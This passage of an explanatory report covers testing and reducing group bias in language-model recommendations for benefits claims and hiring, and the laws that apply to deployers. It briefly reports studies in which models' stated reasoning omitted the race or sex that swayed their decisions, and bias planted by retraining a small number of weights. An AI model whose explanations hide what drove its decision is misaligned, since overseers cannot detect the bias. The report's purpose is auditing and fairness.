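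Such a test can be fairly small if the gap between groups is large. About 40 wrong recommendations per group are enough to distinguish a correction rate of 70% from one of 40%, by the sample-size formula used earlier for selection rates. If the model is right 90% of the time, the agency has to run it on about 400 closed claims per group to find that many mistakes. Distinguishing 70% from 60% takes about 350 mistakes, or 3,500 claims, per group. The agency should also spread the cases over many officials, since one careless reviewer could otherwise produce the whole difference.

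## Reducing the differences and checking the system in use

Officials often pass on a model's unequal recommendations, so a deployer should reduce the inequality before they see the recommendations. The deployer can change the prompt, the case file, the model itself or the way software combines the model's answers. Most of these remedies have worked in at least one test and failed in another, so the deployer also has to check the whole system on its own cases.

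### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is an extra instruction in the prompt. Tamkin and colleagues tested ten on Claude 2.0 in 2023. In one of the most effective, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In another, they told it that the profile showed protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked it to decide as if those characteristics had been redacted. Each instruction reduced the average discrimination score to about 0.15, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to 54%.

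A model that gave everybody the same answer would score zero, so the researchers also compared the new answers with the original ones. The correlation was about 92%, which means the instructions preserved most of the model's distinctions between cases. Nobody could check whether the answers were right, because the 70 decisions were invented and had no correct answers.

Later results are weaker. In the Dutch study with the benefits agency UWV, Huijzer and Chen tested five instructions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The best one combined equality rules, the role of an unbiased expert and step-by-step guidance. On average, it reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%, so a gap of 10 percentage points would shrink to about 7. Across all five, the average reduction was 15% when the prompt stated a person's background and 9% when only a name suggested it. Real files usually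 contain names, so 9% is probably the more realistic figure.

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) tested whether an instruction to be fair to all groups reduced differences in answers to questions that followed real conversations with different people. The number of significant differences between groups fell from 16 to 9 on political questions, but only from 15 to 14 on questions about government benefits.

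Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such instructions can fail when the prompt becomes more realistic. They gave models real résumés with names that signalled race and sex, and always included one of four instructions against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. When they added Meta's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. For Mistral Small, an open model, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points. Deleting the description's phrases about diversity made little difference.

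Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or sex, but none of its explanations mentioned either, so reading them would not have exposed the problem.

The gap may have returned partly because a stricter standard puts different candidates near the threshold, where a small bias can change the answer. If so, the instructions never fully removed the bias, and what remained didn't show up with the simple prompt. Whether or not this explanation is right, a supplier's test with a short prompt is poor evidence of how the model will treat different groups with a deployer's long prompt.

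An instruction can also change answers in ways that a comparison between groups does not detect. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked models to make 65 of the decisions written by Tamkin and colleagues, each with and without the person's race and gender. The table shows the average distance, in log-odds, between the answers given with those details and the "blind" answers given without them.

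| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced the models' preferences between groups, but every instruction moved the answers further from the blind ones. An instruction can do both because it can also push everyone's answer in the same direction. Qwen, for example, became more inclined to say yes. An agency that adds a fairness instruction might therefore unintentionally get a more generous tool. However, the figures do not measure how many decisions changed. If the probability of a yes falls from 99.99% to 99.5%, the log-odds shift by 3.9 but the answer is still yes.

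Fairness instructions can also make group differences worse. *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro, 2026) tested small models that recommended jobs and news. One instruction reduced Llama 3.1's unevenness between age groups by 74% on one measure. But all three instructions nearly tripled the gap between the job lists that Gemma 2 produced for "him", "her" and "them". The study tested lists of suggestions, but fairness instructions could also worsen differences in yes-or-no answers. A fairness instruction is easy to add, and the deployer should test the prompt with and without it.

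### Removing names and traits

Removing a name from a file prevents a model from reacting to it. Christian and Mazor let GPT-4.1 and Qwen each consult a fresh copy of itself that saw the scenario without race or gender. Both models usually adopted the copy's answer, and no significant preference for any group remained. However, the researchers had supplied correctly redacted text. When the models wrote their own redactions, GPT-4.1 left a gendered pronoun in 18% to 33% of them and Qwen in 65% to 78%. A deployer with reliable redaction software doesn't need a second copy of the model, because it can send the model only the redacted file and keep the full file for the official.

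The harder problem is that other details, called proxies, reveal the group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for real Singaporean jobs, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. The jobs did not require any of these. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, could identify the candidate's ethnicity almost perfectly from the language line alone. It could not identify gender from languages, but it could from activities, volunteering and hobbies together.

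Across 18 models, résumés that suggested the applicant was a Chinese or Caucasian man tended to rank highest, and those that suggested a Malay or Indian woman tended to rank lowest. When the models compared each résumé with a plain version, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The average gap was 7.2 points when the models were asked for a short rationale before choosing, but the effect varied between models and was not statistically reliable.

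Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details on purpose, so real résumés would probably reveal less. Some activities, such as a robotics club, may also indicate ability. That cannot explain everything, because the Chinese-associated version won most often in all four models tested even when the résumés differed only in the stated language.

An employer can delete hobbies from an application, and languages too if the job does not need them. A benefits agency has less freedom, because a claimant's account of why they left a job may mention a pregnancy, a mosque or a wheelchair, and the decision may depend on that detail. An agency cannot assess a disability claim without knowing about the disability. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that treating disabled people equally often requires accommodation rather than identical handling. Redaction therefore suits traits that are irrelevant to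 the decision and easy to remove cleanly.

### Editing the model's internal state

As a model reads a file, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. Researchers can find a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait, by averaging them over files about Black people and over files about White people and taking the difference. Karvonen and Marks used such directions to hide race and sex from the later steps of the calculation:

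v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the model's list of numbers at one point, u is the direction for the trait (scaled to length 1), v·u is how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it. If files about White people average 2 along the direction and files about Black people average 6, the edit sets every file's value along the direction to 4 and leaves the rest of v alone. The model applies this edit at every layer and every word.

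In the realistic hiring prompts, the edit kept the gaps below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. It also worked when a résumé had no name suggesting race but mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, instead of Georgetown or Emory, which is an advantage over redaction. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

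The method needs access to the model's internals, so a deployer cannot apply it to a commercial model available only over the internet. Karvonen and Marks tested it on four open models, and only for differences between Black and White candidates and between men and women. An agency concerned about age or disability would have to find and test the directions for those traits itself.

An edit may also leave information about a person's group that doesn't show in the outputs, or remove too much. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits that switched the gender represented in Llama 2, a model from 2023. After the older methods, a separate classifier could recover the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, up from 78% before any edit. A stronger method reduced this to 63%, but it also removed some information about the person's profession, which a model used in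 hiring needs. Accuracy in recovering the profession fell by 6.7 percentage points.

A model's internal information about a trait does not necessarily affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications to Google's Gemma 3. The applications in each pair differed only in a racially associated name, and approval rates were equal. The model's internal states still differed by race, and when the researchers multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40 and fed it back in, nearly all the decisions they were trying to reverse changed. The effect was strong in one racial direction and weak in the other. Because they magnified the difference, the experiment is not evidence that ordinary applicants get unequal treatment. But they were also able to produce consistent bias by retraining fewer than 6,000 of the model's numbers,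 which is a good reason to repeat output tests after any retraining.

### Averaging over orders and reversed questions

Software can cancel much of a model's bias toward a word or a position by asking the same question in several forms. Suppose a model would favour granting a claim by 0.3 in log-odds without such biases, but has a bias of 0.9 toward the word "no" and 0.2 toward whichever answer is listed first. The software asks four versions of the question and reverses the sign of the log-odds for the two that ask about refusal.

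| Question | Answer listed first | Log-odds of granting | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should we grant the claim? | Yes | −0.4 | Refuse |
| Should we grant the claim? | No | −0.8 | Refuse |
| Should we refuse the claim? | Yes | +1.0 | Grant |
| Should we refuse the claim? | No | +1.4 | Grant |
| Average | | +0.3 | Grant |

The average recovers the 0.3. An agency that used only the first question would have refused the claim because of the model's bias toward the word "no".

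This works only if the model responds correctly to the reversal. Some small typed decision models gave almost the same answer after "Is it false that" reversed the question. With such a model, the scores for the two wordings cancel, and every claimant gets an average near the threshold of zero. Software should therefore also record whether the four answers agree, and send the case to an official if they don't. The claim in the table would go to an official under that rule, which seems right for such a close case.

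Order matters even more when a model compares people. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open models pairs of résumés in which one was clearly stronger. Two of the models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat the pair as tied if the results differ.

Averaging across versions does not remove the model's response to the person. If a name lowers the score by 0.2 in every version, it also lowers the average by 0.2. Tan and colleagues averaged over both orders in their comparisons, and the 6.5-point gap between groups remained.

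### Letting the model abstain

Stereotypes have the most influence when a file contains little information, so a deployer can let the model abstain in those cases and have an official decide them. Software can also refer cases to an official when the model's answer is unstable or close to the threshold, but this misses cases where the model confidently gives an answer based on a stereotype.

Referral can replace one group difference with another. Suppose a case takes 2 days with a recommendation and 30 days without one, and the model abstains on 10% of group A's files and 30% of group B's. The average wait is

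- group A: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 days
- group B: 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 30 = 10.4 days

Group B waits more than twice as long. An agency can limit this gap by setting a deadline for referred cases and having the model name the missing document, so staff can request it the same day. It also needs to track waiting times by group.

Some agencies might go further and let the model recommend only approval, with an official deciding all other claims from scratch. The model would then never recommend refusing a claim. But if it recommends approval less often for one group, that group would still wait longer, and officials may start to treat a referral as a sign that the claim is weak.

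### Extracting facts and leaving eligibility to written rules

A deployer can also use the model only to extract facts from the file. For an unemployment claim, the model would record the last day of work, the earnings in the qualifying period and who ended the job, with a page reference for each. Ordinary software would then apply the statute. An official can check these facts against the cited pages much faster than they can check a page of argument, and a claimant can dispute a specific date.

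Extraction is the weak point. Roy and colleagues wrote résumés that met every requirement of a job, deleted the evidence for some requirements, and asked four models to mark each requirement as present, absent or unclear. All four reliably noticed qualifications that the researchers had added. The best model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) detected missing evidence 87% of the time, and the worst (MiniMax-M3) only 26%. Wrongly marking a requirement as met leads to wrongful approvals rather than wrongful refusals, which is less worrying for claimants. But these résumés were short and tidy, and a model could well overlook evidence on page 60 of a transcript, which could lead to a wrongful refusal.

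Small differences in accuracy also grow when a decision depends on several facts. If there are five facts and the model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it gets all five right in 77% of files. If poor transcripts lower that chance to 90% for one group, the model gets all five right in only 59% of that group's files, a gap of 18 percentage points.

Some legal tests require judgement as well as facts, such as whether a worker had "good cause" to quit. If the model filled in a form with a box for "good cause: yes or no", it would still be making the recommendation. Officials should keep deciding those questions. Written rules can also be wrong, as Michigan's fraud system showed, but anyone can read them, and a correction applies to everybody at once.

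### How an accuracy target can hide a difference

A contract may set a single accuracy target, as Nevada's did at 90%. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 appeals from two groups.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Error rate | 7.5% | 20% | 10% |

The tool meets the target but is wrong about one person in five in group B. The supplier could raise the overall figure to 92% by removing 20 errors from group A, which would widen the gap between the groups without reducing the errors in group B.

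A target of 90% for each group would expose the problem, because the tool could then make at most 20 errors in group B. The agency should set separate targets for wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, since a single error rate mixes the two.

The check also needs a large enough sample from the smaller group. If staff checked 100 of these appeals in proportion to each group's share, they would look at 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and might find 6 errors in group A and 4 in group B. Even if the error rates were equal, 4 or more of 10 errors would be in group B about one time in nine. Checking 50 appeals from each group would take the same effort and give a better comparison.

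### When the deployer does not know who belongs to which group

Many agencies do not record race, religion or disability unless the benefit depends on it, so they cannot fill in a table like the one above. Matched tests don't need these records because the auditor chooses the name or trait in each file, but they don't show how real claimants fare.

An agency can ask a sample of claimants for the information and store the answers where neither the model nor the official can see them. Answering should be voluntary, and people who distrust the agency may be the least likely to reply, so the results could miss those with the worst experiences.

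Guessing a person's group from their name or address makes differences look smaller. Suppose the guesses are right for 80% of each group in the example, and wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors. The 320 people labelled as group B would include 160 who really belong to group A. Their measured error rate would be 13.75%, compared with 8.2% for those labelled as group A, so a real gap of 12.5 points would appear as 5.5 points. A gap found using guessed groups is therefore probably larger in reality, and finding no gap is weak evidence that none exists. Names are also almost useless for guessing disability.

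Agencies usually know whether a claimant used an interpreter, asked for large print or sent in a handwritten form. These are not protected characteristics, but they identify people whose files are likely to be garbled or incomplete. An agency could start comparing error rates for these groups immediately.

### Tests before purchase

Before signing a contract, a deployer can test the tool on closed cases that experienced staff have decided again from the full file. The deployer should use its own prompt and files of normal length, since Karvonen and Marks found that their hiring results changed when they added a few paragraphs of context. The deployer can also swap names and other signs of group membership in the same files to create a matched test for each type of case.

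The swaps should reflect the groups the deployer serves, such as Malay and Indian applicants in Singapore. Disability needs a separate test, because the models Wang and colleagues studied treated it differently from race and sex.

A matched test that swaps names can make a useless tool look fair, because a model that approves everyone will pass it. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, MiniMax-M3's score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but it still answered "shortlist" in every run. The deployer should therefore also delete a fact that the law requires from a test application and confirm that the recommendation changes.

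Scores from 0 to 100 distinguished the résumés better than yes-or-no answers did, but the same score could mean different things from different models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no answers ranged from 53 to 73, so a deployer has to set a new cutoff for each model.

Borderline files deserve extra attention here too. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes. But in one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each on the same IT résumé, then 55 and 78 respectively after two qualifications were removed. The researchers chose this pair after seeing the results, and other pairs went the opposite way, so it is not evidence of caste bias. It does suggest that an applicant's score can depend heavily on something irrelevant even when the group averages are equal.

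### A trial beside normal work

The next step is to run the tool on current cases without showing officials its recommendations. Officials decide as usual, so the trial cannot harm any claimant. It also tests the model on the bad scans, missing pages and unusual claims that a set of closed cases may leave out.

Afterwards the agency can compare selection rates and abstentions by group. Where the model and the official disagreed, other staff should decide the case again without knowing which answer came from the model, because the official can be wrong. They should also decide a sample of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. The agency should finish these checks before it shows the recommendations to some officials, chosen at random, and measures how their decisions change.

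### Checks in live use

Once the tool is in use, appeals are a poor way to find its mistakes. The people who appeal are those with the time, confidence and language skills to do so, and wrongful refusals of everyone else go undetected. The agency needs to draw a random sample of refusals from each group and have staff decide those cases again from the full file.

This gives the share of refusals that are wrong. To calculate the wrongful refusal rate, the agency also has to sample approvals. Suppose it refused 400 of 1,000 people in a group and approved 600. Staff find that 10 of 100 sampled refusals and 5 of 100 sampled approvals were wrong. Scaled up, that is 40 wrongful refusals and 570 correct approvals, so the wrongful refusal rate is

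40 / (40 + 570) = 6.6%

With samples of this size, the true rate could be from roughly 4% to 11%, so the agency would have to combine several months of samples before comparing groups.

The agency should repeat the matched tests whenever the supplier updates the model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants, its successor GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black ones, and GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. An employer that kept a correction for the first model's preference after switching to the second would have widened the gap in favour of Black applicants. The agency should also repeat the tests after any change to the prompt or the database of legal texts, which can matter as much as a new model. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available until the agency has finished testing.

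### A condition for stopping

Before it starts using a tool, an agency can write down what result will make it switch the tool off. For example, it might stop using recommendations for a benefit if one group's wrongful refusal rate is more than 5 percentage points above another's and the margin of error for the difference excludes zero. If the agency waits until it finds a problem to decide how serious it is, it will be tempted to explain the problem away, especially after spending money on the tool. The decision to switch it off should belong to someone who is not responsible for the project's savings.

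The condition for stopping use of the tool has to allow for chance. An agency that checks one gap every month at the usual 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), even if the groups fare equally. It could respond to a first alarm by checking a larger sample, and stop using the tool only if that sample confirms the gap. For a very small group, the agency is more likely to miss a serious gap than to raise a false alarm, because the gap may never become statistically significant. The agency could then agree to have officials decide that group's refusals without the tool until it has enough data.

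None of this works if the agency cannot go back to deciding cases by hand. If it has cut the staff who did this, switching off the tool would delay everyone's claims, and managers would have a strong reason to leave it on.

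## What the law requires of the deployer

Few laws require the tests described so far, but several give deployers duties that are hard to meet without running them. The table shows the main rules, which vary by country and between public bodies and employers.

| Rule | Deployers it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on automated decisions | Public bodies and companies in the EU | In force since 2018 |
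| Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR | Public bodies and companies in the UK | In force since February 2026 |
| Public sector equality duty | Public bodies in Great Britain | In force since 2011 |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | Public bodies and employers in the EU | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| Memorandum M-25-21, on high-impact AI | US federal agencies | Agencies had until April 2026 to comply |
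| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, on job discrimination | US employers with at least 15 staff | In force, but the president has told federal agencies not to enforce the part on unequal results |
| Local Law 144, on hiring tools | Employers in New York City | In force since 2023, with weak enforcement |

### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit has such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented to it, or if a law authorises it with safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law.

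In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for an agency to avoid Article 22 by having an official sign every recommendation. The case involved the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It relied on a German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

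The court wanted to close a gap. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it.

A model's recommendation to deny resembles a poor credit score if officials nearly always follow it. But a benefits agency often controls both the model and the final decision, so the gap that worried the court is smaller. The court has apparently not yet ruled on a case like this.

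If an agency's records show that officials follow 990 of every 1,000 recommendations to deny, a claimant can cite them as evidence that the officials draw strongly on the model. The agency might reply that the model was right in those cases and that the officials would have denied the claims anyway. To support this, it would need a comparison group of officials who decided similar cases without the model's recommendation.

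The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft compromise among national governments dropped the change. The current article remains law unless the EU adopts a different text.

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that Britain has already loosened its version, replacing a general prohibition with a more permissive system of safeguards. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". A deployer can let a model make many such decisions, but must inform the person affected and let them comment, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to decisions that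 use sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or religion. A disability benefit claim would therefore normally come under the stricter limits, while a claim that depends only on earnings might not.

What counts as meaningful human involvement is still partly unsettled, because the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published its guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), as a draft in March 2026. A legal briefing from Chambers says that human involvement must be active and genuine, and that the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The experiments on human review suggest that an official with that authority may still approve whatever the model recommends.

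The ICO also examined recruitment tools at more than 30 employers. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the ICO found that employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. Some employers who think they only receive recommendations are therefore probably making automated decisions in the legal sense.

### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the AI Act apply to "high-risk" uses. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* includes evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits, filtering job applications, and helping authorities examine asylum claims. A system can be on this list even if it does not make the final decision.

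The European Commission's *Essential Services* applies the list to particular tools:

| Tool | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Recommends to an official whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk |
| Answers an official's legal questions about one person's eligibility | High-risk |
| Flags benefit applications for a fraud investigation | High-risk |
| Summarises medical reports, if the official must also review the relevant information in them | Exempt |
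| Transcribes and summarises an interview that the official attended and can check | Exempt |
| Translates an application | Exempt |

Amsterdam tested a risk score called Smart Check. *Automatically disadvantaged?* (Max Planck Society, 2025) reports that the tool disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, and that the city suspended it in 2025.

The exemptions are worrying because summaries and transcripts can introduce group differences, as one model's summaries did in the English care-notes study. The exemption for medical summaries depends on the official checking the original reports, but officials use summaries largely to avoid reading them. If officials stop checking the reports, the exemption should no longer apply, although a regulator would have trouble detecting this.

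These views are not binding. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, it planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which gives the official text of the deployer's duties, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

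- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- tell people that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them

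Public authorities must also register their use and may not use a system that is missing from the EU database. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

The duty about input data could cover a garbled transcript, since the deployer chooses the transcription software. The six-month minimum for keeping logs seems too short for benefits cases, because an appeal can take longer. An agency should keep the prompt, the case file, the model's version and its answer until the time for any appeal has passed.

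Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Applied Operations Protocols' compliance guide *Deployer Obligations Apply* lists the contents of this assessment: how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups it will affect, what specific risks of harm it poses, how humans will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. Ordinary private employers do not have to do this assessment for hiring tools.

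The assessment could reveal differences between groups, but the Act does not require a matched test or set a maximum gap. An agency could therefore discuss possible bias in its assessment without measuring it.

### The postponement and the permission to test

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by then get more time:

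| Deployer and system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Benefits agency, system first sold in November 2027 | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |
| Private employer, system first sold in November 2027 | Only if the design changes significantly |
| Either deployer, system first sold in January 2028 | From the first day of use |

Copies of the same system sold after the deadline also get the extra time, so an agency could buy an older product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside a system counts as a significant change to its design. It should, because a new model can change how large a difference between groups is and which group it favors.

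The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment when a use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a deployer can refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment in its fundamental rights assessment instead of writing them again.

The July 2026 regulation also made it easier to measure group differences in real cases. Deployers may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. An agency could reasonably argue that matched tests with invented names cannot measure how often it wrongly refuses real claimants.

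The deployer must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it after correcting the bias. These conditions make sense for privacy, but they make it harder to have an outside auditor check the results or to compare groups over several years. The permission also does not oblige the deployer to look for bias, so an agency that prefers not to know can choose not to collect the data.

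### Assessments in Britain and the United States

Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies in Great Britain to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. This duty covers any tool they use, whether or not the tool makes a decision. Immigration work is partly exempt from the requirement on advancing equality, but the Home Office must still consider whether its asylum tools discriminate.

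The most useful precedent is a 2020 Court of Appeal ruling on facial recognition. The court found that South Wales Police had breached the equality duty because the force never tried to establish whether its software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data secret. The court accepted that there might be commercial reasons for this but held that the police could not delegate their duty. It also held that having officers check each match before acting on it was not enough to meet the duty.

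A council that has never tested its summary tool for differences between men and women may well be in the same position. The duty under section 149 concerns the process, not the result, so a council that measured a gap, considered it properly and kept using the tool could satisfy it, although the gap might still be unlawful discrimination.

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-21. It covers AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or other significant effects, such as one about a federal benefit. Agencies must test such a system before use, write an impact assessment, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and offer affected people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

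The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that explicitly required agencies to assess and mitigate unequal effects between groups and to notify people whom the AI had harmed. The new version still covers civil rights in the impact assessment but gives agencies more freedom to choose what to measure. The new memorandum does not bind state agencies such as Nevada's employment department.

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require deployers to publish numbers. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent bias audit every year and publish the selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. The law does not cover disability or age, and it sets no passing score. The city's rules apply only if the tool's output outweighs every other factor or can override human judgement. An employer can therefore skip the audit by arguing that its recruiters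 treat the tool's recommendation as one factor among several.

Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies.

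### Which group differences are unlawful

American law usually requires proof of intent to establish disparate treatment. In the humanities grants case, the government had asked about protected characteristics, and it could not defend itself by blaming ChatGPT. Epstein Becker Green, an employment law firm, sees the ruling as a warning against using AI to discriminate.

Intent is harder to prove when an employer asks a neutral question and the model has a hidden bias towards one group. Employers have an incentive not to test for such bias, because an employer that never tests can plead ignorance, while one that keeps using the model after a matched test shows a difference may appear to intend it. Courts have yet to settle how intent applies in these cases.

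In Britain, direct discrimination does not require a bad motive, and a deployer generally cannot justify it unless it is based on age. If changing only a claimant's stated race changes the outcome, the claimant would probably have a strong case regardless of what the deployer knew.

These laws protect everybody, and the US Supreme Court confirmed in June 2025 that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard when they sue over job discrimination. The small preferences for women and Black candidates found in many tests of language models are therefore also a legal risk for employers.

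Disparate impact, or unequal results from a neutral practice, works differently. In a Title VII case the court asks three questions:

1. Does the practice cause a substantial difference between groups?
2. If so, can the employer show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business?
3. If it can, is there another practice that would serve the employer as well with a smaller difference, and has the employer refused to adopt it?

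Language models make the third question unusually important, because an employer can try another prompt or model on the same files within hours. A plaintiff who had the right records could do the same.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the disparate impact theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The federal employment regulator (the EEOC) also deleted its guidance on unequal results from AI hiring tools. The law firm Fisher Phillips expected few or no new federal cases, but more claims by states and private individuals.

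This retreat leaves a bigger gap in benefits than in hiring. Job applicants can still sue over unequal results under Title VII, but in 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that individuals cannot do so under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. That left enforcement to federal agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules on unequal results. A claimant who loses benefits because a neutral instruction works badly for one racial group may therefore have no federal discrimination claim without evidence of intent.

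According to Trump's order, liability for unequal results pushes employers to treat individuals unequally, balancing their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The concern has some basis, because if more people in one group are entitled to a benefit, an agency that feared lawsuits might refuse some of them to close the gap in selection rates. But the law already lets a deployer justify such a gap.

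Supporters of disparate impact claims argue that a neutral practice can exclude people without anyone intending it, and that intent is hard to prove even when it exists. According to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, AARP, a large organisation for older Americans, supports allowing such claims in the lawsuit against Workday described below.

The supporters have the stronger argument about language models. A model has no intent for a court to find, and nobody may have noticed that the transcription software garbles certain accents. If only intentional discrimination is unlawful, the deployer has little legal reason to check for such errors.

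State laws differ on whether AI discrimination must be intentional to be unlawful. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating. A Texas law that took effect on the same day prohibits AI discrimination only when it is intentional, and provides that unequal results alone do not prove intent. A hiring tool that unintentionally produces unequal results could therefore violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

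EU law prohibits indirect discrimination unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. The race directive applies this rule to both employment and social security, but the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies it only to employment. A disabled benefit claimant may therefore need to rely on national law.

Lowering the threshold for one group to remove a gap could itself be unlawful, because Title VII forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests according to race or sex. Changes that apply to every file, such as better transcription, a clearer question or redacted names, are safer.

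### Whether the deployer or the vendor answers

The deployer is usually liable for its decisions, whatever software it used. Connecticut made this explicit for employers in a law that took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that the law bars them from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. It is less clear when the vendor is also liable.

In the main American test case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the recruitment software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools screened out applicants because of their age, race and disability. Workday replied that it was not the employer. According to the law firm Akin, the judge allowed the claims to proceed because it was plausible that employers had delegated the work of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, making it their "agent". The judge was ruling only on Mobley's allegations, and nobody has yet proved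 that the software discriminated.

Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over unequal results. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts, for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits, have agreed, while the California district court hearing the case ruled the other way in 2017. Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claims, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she had also allowed claims under California law.

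More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up this group, and opposed separate classes for race, sex, age and disability that it said could include millions of applicants. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's main arguments:

- There is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined.
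- Each employer turns the features on and configures them, and its own staff decide whom to reject.
- The data contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age.
- Applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

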